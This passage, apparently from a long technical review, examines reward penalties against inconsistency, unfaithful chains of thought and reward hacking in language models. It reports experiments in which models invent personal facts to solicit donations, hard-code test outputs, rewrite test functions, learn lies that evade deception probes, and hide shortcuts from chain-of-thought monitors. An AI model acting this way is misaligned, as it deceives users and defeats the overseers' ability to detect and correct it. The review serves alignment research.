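- −2 for a repetitive or inconsistent reply

To detect inconsistency, Shi and colleagues kept a record of five facts about the conversation, such as whether the user had children or wanted to donate. A reply that began "Thanks for your donation" after the user had refused to donate contradicted the record. They also tried a contradiction classifier trained on everyday chat, but it worked poorly on conversations about charity.

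Training with these rewards had little visible effect on consistency. Each version of the chatbot spoke to 50 people, who rated its consistency at 4.17 out of 5 with reinforcement learning and 3.98 without it. The share of candidate replies that were neither repetitive nor inconsistent was slightly lower with reinforcement learning (84.4% versus 85.3%). Average donations were also lower ($0.53 versus $0.62), although groups of 50 are too small to establish a difference. Both versions used a filter that discarded inconsistent replies before the user saw them, and the filter probably affected consistency more than the penalty did.

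Shi and colleagues used an earlier version of the reward that favoured replies a classifier labelled persuasive, which led to reward hacking. The classifier was 79.4% accurate and tended to favour common sentences, so the model learned to produce them all the time.

The chatbot's conversations also show that it could be consistent without being honest. It told one user that it had a daughter and knew how it felt to go to bed hungry. The user donated $1 and gave it full marks for consistency. The claim contradicted nothing the chatbot had said, so a consistency penalty would not have applied. Users learned only at the end that they had been talking to a chatbot.

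Research on consistent personas has the same limitation. A persona is a set of invented facts that a chatbot should not contradict, such as having a daughter, so a chatbot can be consistent and still make false claims about itself. Shi and colleagues describe two methods from 2020 that don't use reinforcement learning. Margaret Li and colleagues added a term to supervised training that makes contradictory replies less likely, and Song and colleagues detected contradictory replies and rewrote them.

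#### Positions of a candidate or client

A campaign or a law firm would want to hold a model to its client's position. El and Zou's election task gives the model a candidate's biography, which is close to a stated position, but the reward depends only on votes and does not penalise departures from the biography. A trainer could penalise statements that a contradiction classifier flags as conflicting with the candidate's platform.

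The deterrence inequality then gives the minimum penalty weight λ. Suppose the task reward is the share of 20 simulated voters who prefer the statement, and changing sides on a popular issue wins four more voters, which raises the reward by 0.2. If the classifier flags half of such reversals and has no false positives, λ must exceed 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

A contradiction classifier would miss positions that the model invents. If the platform doesn't mention property tax, a promise to cut it contradicts nothing, just as "silicone" contradicted nothing in the product description. An entailment check would catch the promise, but it would also flag every background fact that isn't in the platform. One solution is to apply the entailment check only to claims about what the candidate believes or will do, and to check other factual claims against the evidence.

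### Justified changes of mind

The main objection to consistency penalties is that they also punish a speaker for correcting a mistake. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model earns 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and loses λ if it contradicts its earlier claim. New evidence then reduces the probability that the claim is true to p. Repeating the claim earns p on average, and reversing it earns 1 − p − λ, so reversing pays only when

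p < (1 − λ) / 2

Without a penalty, the model does best by reversing whenever the claim is more likely false than true. At λ = 0.3, reversing is better only if the probability that the claim is true is below 0.35, and at λ = 0.6 only if it is below 0.2. At λ = 1 or more, reversing never earns more than repeating. When the probability is between the threshold and 0.5, training rewards the model for repeating a claim it has reason to think is false, so the consistency penalty directly encourages dishonesty. The penalty also favours vague first statements, which are harder to contradict later.

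The objection is weak for promises, and there is also a case for some pressure toward consistency in factual claims. A seller who tells each buyer something different, or drops a true statement as soon as a buyer objects, isn't responding to evidence.

Shi and colleagues' record could partly remedy this, because it changes during the conversation. One user first said that she couldn't afford to give but later offered 50 cents, and thanking her was then consistent with the record. But this helps only when the user changes position. The chatbot's own replies have to match the current record, so the detector would flag the chatbot correcting itself before the record could change.

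The trainer could instead exempt a reversal if the model cites new evidence for it. The detector would have to check that the evidence is real, since Wei and colleagues' prosecutors readily invented documents when it helped them.

Another possible rule compares the model's statement with the answer from a frozen copy of the model that sees all the evidence but not the earlier claim. This rule penalizes any difference, whether or not the model has changed its position. The table applies these rules to a seller describing a house, assuming the detector and the frozen copy make no mistakes.

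| What the seller does | Any contradiction | Contradiction without real evidence | Difference from frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws a claim about the boiler after reading the surveyor's report | Fires | – | – |
| Drops a true claim because the buyer keeps objecting | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Withdraws a true claim, citing an invented report | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Repeats a claim that the surveyor's report has disproved | – | – | Fires |
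| Breaks a promise to hold the house | Fires | Fires | – |

The frozen copy gives the best results for factual claims, including when the seller should have changed its position but didn't. It can't be used to assess promises, for which a contradiction penalty is still the right choice. A trainer could use both, provided the detector can distinguish promises from factual claims.

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested these remedies, but Wei and colleagues' results are relevant to setting up the frozen copy. Their models recognised more fabrications when questioned outside the conversation, and when questioned before persuasion training rather than after. The trainer should therefore freeze the copy before training begins and question it without the sales conversation. The copy would still sometimes be wrong about the evidence, and the penalty would then push the seller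 to repeat the copy's errors.

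## Penalties on unfaithful reasoning

Developers train many language models to write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. They can penalise this reasoning when it makes a claim that the source documents don't support, or when it leaves out what produced the answer, such as a hint in the prompt or a shortcut past the tests. An omitted cause is much harder to penalise than an unsupported claim because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

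### Checking each step against the source

Rewarding only the final answer reinforces every sentence that leads to a right answer, even if the sentence is unsupported. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models a question and a passage containing the answer. On questions about news articles, the passage supported 67.4% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only 6% of its chains of thought had no unsupported sentences. Some unsupported sentences hardly affected the answer, and 39% of the chains had no unsupported claims in the sentences that affected it most.

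Their method, FaithRL, changes GRPO in three ways:

1. A classifier called HHEM-2.1 checks each sentence of the reasoning against the passage.
2. At the first unsupported sentence, the program cuts the reasoning, keeps everything before the cut and has the model write a new continuation. Training uses both versions.
3. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets −1. If it is right, the answer and each supported sentence get +1, and each unsupported sentence gets −1.

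Suppose the model writes five sentences, invents a date in the third and still answers correctly. An answer-only reward gives all five sentences +1, while FaithRL gives the third −1. Each token's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for all tokens in the group, and is not divided by the standard deviation.

The new continuation provides a second signal. Suppose the original version ends in a wrong answer, which earns −1, and the rewritten version ends in a right answer, which earns +1. The two sentences they share get the average, 0. The invented date and everything after it get −1, and the replacement gets +1. Comparing the two versions therefore penalises the faulty step even without a separate reward for each sentence.

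#### Padding the reasoning

Rewarding each supported sentence led to reward hacking, because a model can earn more by repeating true statements. In an example from Nie and colleagues, the model was asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. It repeatedly stated which director made which film, but gave the relevant dates once and never compared them.

They responded by penalizing redundancy. For each supported sentence, the program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the two are nearly the same, it subtracts 0.2 for each time the reasoning has returned to that earlier sentence, so the fifth return gets 0 instead of 1. The penalty can't take the reward below 0, so on a hard question where most attempts fail and the group's average is negative, a padded sentence in a right answer can still have a positive advantage. A separate penalty for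 repeated phrases covers some of these cases.

### Results on small models

Nie and colleagues trained three models and tested each on five question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the average share of answers that the passage supported and then the accuracy score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. FSPO is an earlier method that averages the step scores over the whole chain.

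| Training | DeepSeek 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 / 44.9 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 90.1 / 69.3 |
| GRPO, answer only | 77.3 / 38.7 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 69.9 |
| FSPO | 69.5 / 54.2 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 90.2 / 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 / 62.3 | 83.5 / 65.1 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

The paper reports average gains of 7.29% in accuracy and 1.73% in faithfulness over the best rival method. These appear to be relative gains, since the absolute differences are about 4.4 and 1.3 percentage points. Answer-only GRPO lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy. This is odd for a method that rewards only correct answers, and may mean this baseline was poorly tuned.

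The improvement in the reasoning was larger. The share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when it answered correctly and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it answered wrongly. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 8.3% to 5.4% and from 19.7% to 11.5%, respectively. A different model from the training classifier judged the sentences, so the trained models had not simply learned to get past that classifier. By contrast, answer-only GRPO made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less faithful.

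The penalty on individual sentences doesn't explain the gain by itself. When Nie and colleagues kept the sentence rewards but removed the resampling, the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful 67.2% of the time, barely more than before training and well below the 77.3% for answer-only GRPO. Showing the model a better continuation seems to have mattered more than penalizing the bad sentence, even though 61% of the new continuations still contained an unsupported claim, compared with 88% of the originals.

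Compared with human labels on 200 responses, the classifier had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%. If these figures refer to unsupported sentences, it missed about one in six of them, and about one in seven of its flags was wrong. Li and Shi's agent stopped completing tasks when only 6% of flags were wrong. FaithRL may tolerate more errors because a false flag affects one sentence, while the right answer keeps its full reward. Still, replacing the classifier with Qwen3-8B lowered the share of faithful answers from 91.5% to 83.4% for the largest of the three models.

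*FaithRL* (2026), a separate method published in the same month under the same name, also rewards individual steps. It reports a sustained rise in the share of faithful steps, and no meaningful improvement with GRPO or TruthRL.

#### Why unsupported reasoning matters when the answer is right

Nie and colleagues tested whether unsupported steps do harm even when the chain reaches a right answer. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported sentences in such chains. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. These rates overstate the danger, because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each case and Nie and colleagues kept the one that caused the most errors. On a set of questions like these, the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful 65.5% of the time after FaithRL and 52.9% after answer-only GRPO, so removing unsupported steps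 helped with related questions.

None of this shows that the reasoning produced the answer. For example, the seller might base a suggested price on a figure in the owner's note but cite nearby sales instead. If the documents include those sales, every sentence passes the check and the seller receives the full reward for a misleading account. FaithRL makes the reasoning more faithful to its source, but its experiments don't test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer.

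### Why rewarding the answer doesn't produce disclosure

Suppose a prompt contains a hint and two sampled responses both give the answer it suggests. One chain of thought mentions the hint, and the other presents a calculation that had no effect on the answer. Both responses receive the same reward and have the same advantage, so training does not favour the one that mentions the hint. A length penalty would favour the one that omits it if mentioning the hint takes extra words.

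The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) that models often failed to mention cues that had demonstrably changed their answers. When a hack took little reasoning, models often used it without saying so. Pan and colleagues report that training on outcomes improved faithfulness at first but that the improvement then levelled off.

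Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, offer a possible reason for the early gain. If the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours answer C, writing about this hint lets the model weigh the professor's expertise against the other evidence, which helps it answer correctly. The benefit disappears when following the hint takes no thought, which might explain why the improvement stops.

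Researchers disagree about how reinforcement learning affects faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often a model's answer depended on its written steps. On mathematics, the figure was 4% for DeepSeek's general-purpose V3.2 and 91% for its reasoning model R1-32B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini had a similar gap, at 9% and 88%, but results for Grok and Gemini didn't fit the pattern. *RFEval* (2026), which alters a model's reasoning and observes how the model responds, found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, with accurate answers accompanied by incoherent "reasoning shells". The models in these comparisons differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning. An answer can also depend on the written steps when those steps omit a hint the model used, so high dependence is only weak evidence that a model discloses such hints.

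### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues use measures of sufficiency, completeness and necessity to test whether information reaches the answer through the reasoning, and they also apply this idea in training. They leave GRPO's sampled answers, rewards and advantages unchanged and modify only the parameter update, so that training strengthens the route from prompt to reasoning to answer more than the direct route from prompt to answer.

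They tried four versions. In the table, "CoT" stands for chain of thought, and the last column is about models that learned to pass visible tests with a stored list of answers.

| Method | What changes during the update | Effect on hints in arithmetic | Effect on shortcuts in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't draw on the prompt directly | More mentions | More visible |
| Gradient mask | Answer tokens can draw on the prompt, but training doesn't reinforce that link | More mentions | Still hidden |
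| CoT gradient | Only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute to parameter changes | More mentions | More visible, and most stable |
| FACT | A small disturbance makes the model's internal representation of the prompt less reliable | More mentions | More visible |

#### Hinted arithmetic

Jia and colleagues first trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems that included a note saying a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under ordinary GRPO, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often but seldom mentioned them.

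All four methods made the model mention the hint much more often. A model could add a sentence about the hint without using it, so Jia and colleagues also ran a better test than counting mentions. They changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the reasoning. After ordinary training, the answer depended mainly on the value in the prompt. With CoT gradient and the two masks, it depended at least about as much on the value in the reasoning as on the one in the prompt. CoT gradient also gave clearly higher accuracy on problems with wrong hints.

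#### Code repair and ordinary mathematics

In the second task, Gemma models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters repaired faulty programs and earned reward for passing visible tests. With every method, the smaller model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, because it had learned to hard-code the expected outputs. Under ordinary GRPO, its reasoning described a normal bug fix. With CoT gradient, update mask or FACT, the hard-coded outputs usually appeared in the reasoning too.

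The main measure of disclosure was whether the code for the stored answers appeared in the chain of thought. Seeing that code would help someone monitoring the reasoning, but it isn't an admission that the program cheats, and a user who reads only the final program wouldn't see it. Using a judge model to check for an explicit account of the shortcut gave similar results.

The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to an unfamiliar situation. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without any hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. The two masks needed too much memory at this size, so the researchers compared only CoT gradient with ordinary GRPO. The two models had similar accuracy without hints and followed wrong hints at similar rates. Over training, the ordinary GRPO model became less likely to mention the hints it followed,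 while the CoT gradient model's reasoning contained the hint's value in about 90% of the cases where it followed the hint.

These methods don't need a penalty weight or a detector in the reward. They also don't lower the reward for a shortcut, so we have no reason to expect them to stop a model from cheating, and in the code task they didn't. Jia and colleagues' measures of information flow also improved, but these measures rely mainly on gradients, which the methods manipulate, so the changes in behaviour are the more convincing result.

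### Rewarding disclosure

A trainer can also reward disclosure. Jia and colleagues describe several attempts to do this. Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that helps a second model predict what the first would do if the prompt were different. A chain of thought that leaves out a decisive hint would score poorly, because the second model wouldn't predict that the answer changes when the hint does. Anwar and colleagues (2026) propose training objectives that improve a monitor's accuracy, and Turpin and colleagues (2025) train models to disclose when they are exploiting a reward.

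*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can decline to act, rewarded a model when changing its reasoning changed its behaviour. The model did no better on any faithfulness test than the original model or one trained only for accuracy, and even the quantity the reward targeted didn't improve. The paper suggests that the reward mostly detected whether a block of reasoning was present, so a model could score well without using the content. A better test would replace the reasoning with filler in the same format and reward the model only for the additional effect of the content.

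The result doesn't rule out a small benefit. When the researchers repeated the accuracy training with three random seeds, the results differed more between those runs than between reward designs.

A disclosure bonus can also be large enough to make a shortcut more rewarding than an honest solution. If each earns a reward of 1, and admitting the shortcut adds 0.2, the admitted shortcut earns 1.2, compared with 1 for the honest solution. To prevent this, the trainer has to give the same bonus for an accurate account of honest work, or train the reports with a separate reward.

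### The case against penalising incriminating reasoning

If a judge reads the chain of thought and subtracts a penalty whenever it reveals a shortcut, a model that takes the same shortcut without mentioning it keeps the full reward. Training can therefore teach the model to stop mentioning the shortcut while still taking it. A heavier penalty only widens the gap in reward between omitting the shortcut and disclosing it.

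When training teaches a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, the model evades detection, as it could with any other detector. But the developer loses more than when a model evades an ordinary output classifier, because the reasoning could also have revealed shortcuts that nobody had thought to test for. According to Hu and colleagues, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2025 that supervising the chain of thought can reduce reward hacking, but that too much of this training risks teaching models to hide their intent.

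Chua and Evans argue that reward models that read the reasoning along with the answer give the trained model an incentive to write whatever reasoning scores well. People may prefer a short, confident explanation to one full of doubts and reversals, even if the latter is a better record of how the model reached its answer.

#### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI tries to keep chains of thought away from automated graders during reinforcement learning and treats exposure as an error. It built a system to detect it, scanned earlier training runs and found that some graders had seen the reasoning of recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assesses OpenAI's account in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and says the affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

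Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had already affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes.

OpenAI concluded that its own mistake probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and results on a test of how well monitors can use the models' reasoning stayed stable during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on this test.

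Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agrees, and says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern raised by the exposure. But the comparison of scores would miss a small effect. Graders that never see the reasoning can disagree with one another when their instructions differ slightly. If they disagree 3% of the time, the comparison wouldn't detect a further 1% caused by seeing the reasoning. Frontier training runs are so large that even a weak, rare penalty might train a model to stop mentioning something important, such as a misaligned goal, without changing its score on the monitoring test. The reviewer roughly estimates a 3% chance that the training suppressed evidence of this kind.

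### The case for some supervision of reasoning

Reasoning can become less faithful even when it isn't part of the reward. Answer-only training made the reasoning less faithful to the passage in Nie and colleagues' experiments, and it produced models that used hints and shortcuts without mentioning them in experiments by Jia and colleagues. Redwood's reviewer says that training on final outputs can also change the chain of thought, and that developers sometimes train new models on older models' outputs, which can pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. These effects may matter more than a small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning, so the reviewer thinks it would be a mistake to focus too heavily on preventing such grading.

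Supervising the reasoning can also reduce cheating. Hu and colleagues say it is most likely to work on complex tasks, where a model has to work out a hack over many steps and often reveals its plan. Even on these tasks, a trainer can often get the benefit without grading the reasoning. If a chain of thought reveals that a test accepts stored answers, the trainer can fix the test so that the shortcut earns no reward, whether or not the model mentions it.

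The objection is weaker for sentences that the source doesn't support. An invented date is itself a fault, so when a model stops writing invented dates, it removes the fault as well as the evidence. But the same penalty could discourage a model from truthfully reporting an improper influence. If the seller wrote, "I am using the owner's figure because the owner told me to", and the checker had only the sales records, it would flag the sentence as unsupported. The checker therefore needs to see the whole prompt, including instructions and hints, and should exempt sentences about the model's own reasons.

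Nie and colleagues' checker compares sentences only with the passage, and they don't report whether FaithRL changes how often a model's reasoning mentions using a hint. Running the same hint tests before and after training would show whether the cleaner reasoning reveals less about how the model reached its answers.

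## Whether penalties stop reward hacking

In controlled tests, some penalties have cut cheating from most of a model's successes to a few per cent, and others have made almost no difference. Penalties worked best when detected cheating scored well below an honest failure and the detector caught nearly every form of cheating the model tried.

Only one of the four main sets of experiments penalised lies. In it, Cundy and Gleave trained models to answer questions about facts given in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues penalised shortcuts in code. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) penalised models for rewriting tests, agreeing with patients' mistaken ideas and inventing biographical facts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) penalised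 verbal habits that raised a reward model's scores without improving the answers.

| Behaviour penalised | Model size (parameters) | Detector | Size of the penalty | Runs per setting | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about the prompt | 8 billion | Probe, with experts checking its flags | 3 points, for a lie that gains 1 | At least 2 | Not measured |
| Coding shortcuts | 8 billion | Probe | Up to 0.5, 1, 2 or 10 points, where a pass earns 1 | 8–16 | More honest solutions in most settings |
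| Rewritten tests, flattery, invented facts | 4 billion | Probe or judge model | 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct answer | 10 | Ranged from no loss to collapse |
| Verbal habits | 35 billion | Judge model | 0.5 points per habit | 1 | Higher benchmark scores |

### Lies about facts in the prompt

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a prompt, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, the prompt tells an app's assistant that the app recommended age-inappropriate content to under-age users. The company's chief financial officer then asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if the prompt contradicts it, so strictly speaking the test measures source faithfulness. But the prompt gives the model the facts, so a false denial is more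 likely to be a lie than a mistake.

The scoring imitates a company whose cheap reviewers prefer lies they haven't noticed to the truth, and whose experts check every reply that the probe flags. A missed lie scores 2 points, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1, so honesty should score higher on average than lying once the probe catches more than a third of lies. Cundy and Gleave used these points to simulate choices between replies and trained a reward model on the choices. They then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to score well with that reward model.

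The trained model lied in 8% of its replies when the probe caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the probe caught 57%. The original Llama lied in 22%. The switch from mostly deceptive to mostly honest models came at a detection rate of about 60% according to the paper's appendix, but nearer 70% according to its main discussion. With a more accurate reward model, which learned from the points themselves, the switch came at about 75%.

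### Why catching a third of lies was not enough

The one-third threshold assumes that all lies are equally easy to catch, but a lie that the probe misses always receives a reward of 2. Where training failed, the models kept lying but had learned to do so in ways the probe did not flag.

Noise in the simulated choices can't explain the gap. A reviewer picks a missed lie over the truth 73% of the time. According to the paper, a reviewer picks a caught lie over the truth 5% of the time, although the points imply 12%. With either figure, the reviewer picks the truth more than half the time once the probe catches 34–38% of lies, far below 60%.

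GRPO sometimes produced an honest model even though a missed lie always earns more than the truth, partly because the reward model had few missed lies to learn from. At a detection rate of 95%, only one in 20 lies in its training data is missed, so it has trouble learning to tell missed lies from caught ones. The more accurate reward model recognised about 55% of missed lies when the probe caught 70% of lies, and about 35% when the probe caught 88%. Over the same range, the share of the trained model's replies that were lies fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's difficulty alone explains such a large fall.

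This protection is accidental. The better reward model, normally an advantage, here gave the language model more accurate information about which lies would succeed.

#### The role of KL regularisation

KL regularisation also kept some of the models honest, because the reference model in these runs rarely lied. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, models trained with a KL weight β below 0.05 told lies that the probe missed in about 90% of replies. Lying fell towards zero as β increased. With a probe that caught 91% of lies, changing β made much less difference.

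*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Cundy and Gleave co-wrote, reports a similar pattern for coding. Penalties from a deception probe produced honest policies when both the penalty weight and the KL weight were high enough. But a strong KL term isn't always necessary. When Jiang and colleagues cut the KL weight β from 0.1 to 0.0001 and kept a heavy penalty (λ = 10), only 2.8% of the programs that passed were cheats.

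*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the prompt text, not to its answers. Across three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. This method needs no detector, so it avoids the problem of rewarding cheats that a detector misses. But it doesn't directly train the model to replace a cheat it already uses with honest behavior.

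#### The role of exploration

GRPO can find a lie that earns a high reward because it learns from the model's own attempts. Cundy and Gleave compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns only from a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies.

Under DPO, lying increased gradually as the detection rate fell, but stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. In one run with a probe that caught 82% of lies, 15% of replies were lies. With a mediocre detector, DPO was therefore much safer than GRPO, though GRPO reached a lower lying rate of 8% with a detector that caught 95% of lies.

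The comparison leaves out the performance a developer might lose by choosing DPO. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that training on the model's own attempts usually performs better. Their dataset also doesn't measure whether one honest reply is more useful than another, so it can't show how much an honesty penalty reduces task performance.

#### What the experts contributed

Having experts check every flag takes a lot of work. With 60,000 truthful and 60,000 deceptive replies, a probe that flags 80% of lies and 1% of truths would send 48,600 replies to the experts.

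Cundy and Gleave also tried penalising every reply the probe flagged, without checking whether it was a lie. The results were similar at detection rates between 50% and 90%, but lying increased again above 90%. At these higher rates the probe also flagged more honest replies, including over 10% of them at a detection rate of 99%. These results are preliminary, and one unusually deceptive run at a detection rate of 95% may account for part of the increase. Still, this version is closer to an ordinary reward penalty than the main experiment is, since few trainers can afford to have an expert check every flagged reply.

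The experts could also check replies at random. The total budget in this example, including the 6,000 labels used to train the probe, is 54,600 checks, enough for 45.5% of the replies. A lie would then earn 2 − 3 × 0.455 = 0.64 on average, less than the 1 for the truth. (The paper gives −0.29, which does not follow from its formula.) Random checks would also leave no kind of lie that the model could learn to tell without risk of being caught.

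Random checks work here only because half of the replies are lies. If 1% were lies, the probe would flag about 1.8% of all replies and catch 80% of the lies. Checking 1.8% of replies at random would catch only 1.8% of the lies, so lying would earn more reward than honesty.

### Coding shortcuts at different penalty weights

Jiang and colleagues provide the clearest test of the penalty weight. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with visible tests. The model couldn't edit the tests, but it could still cheat by storing the expected outputs or treating the visible inputs as special cases.

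The prompt told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and said that a program that recognised the example inputs would count as a success. A model that does this isn't deceiving anyone, so the results bear on honesty only by analogy. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 22% of attempts with this permission and 0.9% without it.

Each training step used eight attempts at one problem, and most runs lasted 120 steps. Jiang and colleagues tested the model on 60 new problems every 20 steps and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each passing program was honest. The table shows averages over steps 20–120 for runs whose training problems included some with deliberately wrong tests. The self-report probe, a rival detector, adds a question about whether the model responded truthfully and a fixed answer of "Yes", then reads the model's internal states.

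| Penalty weight λ | HACKTRACE: cheating share of passes | HACKTRACE: honest passes per attempt | Self-report: cheating share of passes | Self-report: honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 38.8% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 28.5% |

With HACKTRACE, a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 did almost nothing, as expected when a caught cheat still earns more reward than an honest failure. At λ = 1, the results improved with time. In six runs that continued to step 360, HACKTRACE cut cheating to 0.0% of passes over the last 100 steps, and 21.3% of attempts passed honestly. In the matching self-report runs, 50.9% of passes still involved cheating.

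Across the settings Jiang and colleagues tested with λ at 2 or 10, HACKTRACE reduced cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, probably because shortcuts had been replacing real attempts at problems the model could solve. Not all of these honest programs were correct, but the share of attempts that were honest and also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6% without a penalty to about 16–17% with one.

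The evidence that heavy penalties work is strong for this task, but the ranking of the two detectors is less certain. At λ = 2, the cheating share with the self-report probe is 15.5% across eight runs in one results table and 2.8% across four runs in another. The figures for one of the baselines without a penalty also differ, at 85.1% and 93.4%. These differences don't change the contrast between heavy penalties and none, but they show how much an average can depend on which runs it includes.

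#### When the model stopped writing programs

The heaviest penalty could also lead the model to submit empty programs instead of solving the task. Jiang and colleagues continued ten pairs of runs at λ = 10 to step 360. With one version of the self-report probe, honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts at step 120 to 2.2% at step 360, when the model was submitting an empty program in 90% of attempts. With HACKTRACE, honest passes were still at 21.8% at the same step.

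The self-report probe's penalty was 10 times its score, which took an average of 1.99 points from honest passing programs. HACKTRACE took an average of 0.05 points from them. A pass earned only 1 point, so the model trained with the probe often did better by submitting nothing. The probe was fairly accurate when judged by a cut-off, as only 2.9% of honest passing programs scored 0.5 or more late in the first 120 steps, but the penalty used the score itself.

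Neither detector's runs produced any cheating passes at step 360, so a trainer who measured only cheating would have rated them equally successful.

Better labels seem to have fixed the problem. The first self-report probe had learned from labels that missed many failed attempts at cheating. After Jiang and colleagues retrained the probe on more complete labels, the model kept an honest pass rate of 26.2% over steps 260–360. With a HACKTRACE detector trained on the same labels, the rate was 19.9%, but the difference could be due to chance.

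### Random and systematic errors

Wong and colleagues tested whether a detector's accuracy before training predicts how well it works as a penalty. In their coding task, Qwen3-4B received a reward of 0.5 for a program that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests, but it could replace the function that ran those tests. Without a penalty, it learned to do this in all ten runs. With penalties based on a probe or on a language-model judge, it still hacked the reward in most runs, although both detectors had seemed accurate before training.

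Wong and colleagues then simulated detectors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented hacking at least as well as real detectors that were equally or more accurate before training. Unlike random mistakes, the real detectors' mistakes followed patterns, which a model can learn.

The expected rewards are consistent with the result for the simulated 90% detector. With a penalty of 3, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that passes 35% of the time earns more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. At 70% accuracy, a hack earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. The real detectors did no better than a simulated detector that, by this calculation, was too inaccurate to make honest attempts earn more than hacks.

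Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the choice of judge still affected the results. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Wong and colleagues suggest that more capable judges remain more reliable as the trained model changes, though they tested only four judges.

Heavier penalties and lower cut-offs suppressed hacking more, while light penalties that applied rarely had no effect. But the largest penalty, set at twice the reward for a correct answer and scaled by the detector's score, made 40% of runs collapse into giving almost only wrong answers. These runs would score well on a measure of hacking alone, as would the empty programs in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

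#### Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

A trainer can also discard flagged answers, so that they have no influence on the update. This avoids penalising honest answers that the detector flags by mistake, but unlike a penalty, it doesn't make flagged cheats less likely. Training also still reinforces any cheat that the detector misses.

Early runs of the same coding task, with three seeds per setting, compared penalising flagged answers with discarding them at several levels of detector accuracy. With perfect labels, hacking stayed at about 0% with penalties but rose to 0.9% with discarding, and the model trained with discarding increasingly replaced the test function even when its own program was correct. Across all the detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four of the runs that discarded answers and in one that penalised them. However, coding performance was about 2.3 percentage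 points higher with discarding at the same detector accuracy.

Wong and colleagues recommend discarding when the detector is a probe, because a penalty gives the model more feedback about the probe's outputs. But in the ten-seed experiments, hacking still occurred in some runs that used discarding, and discarding had no advantage over a penalty when the detector was a language-model judge.

The conference version of this benchmark, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reports that models trained with its best methods performed as well as models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The later experiments had less encouraging results for ordinary detectors, and they are better evidence because each setting has more runs.

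#### Flattery and invented facts

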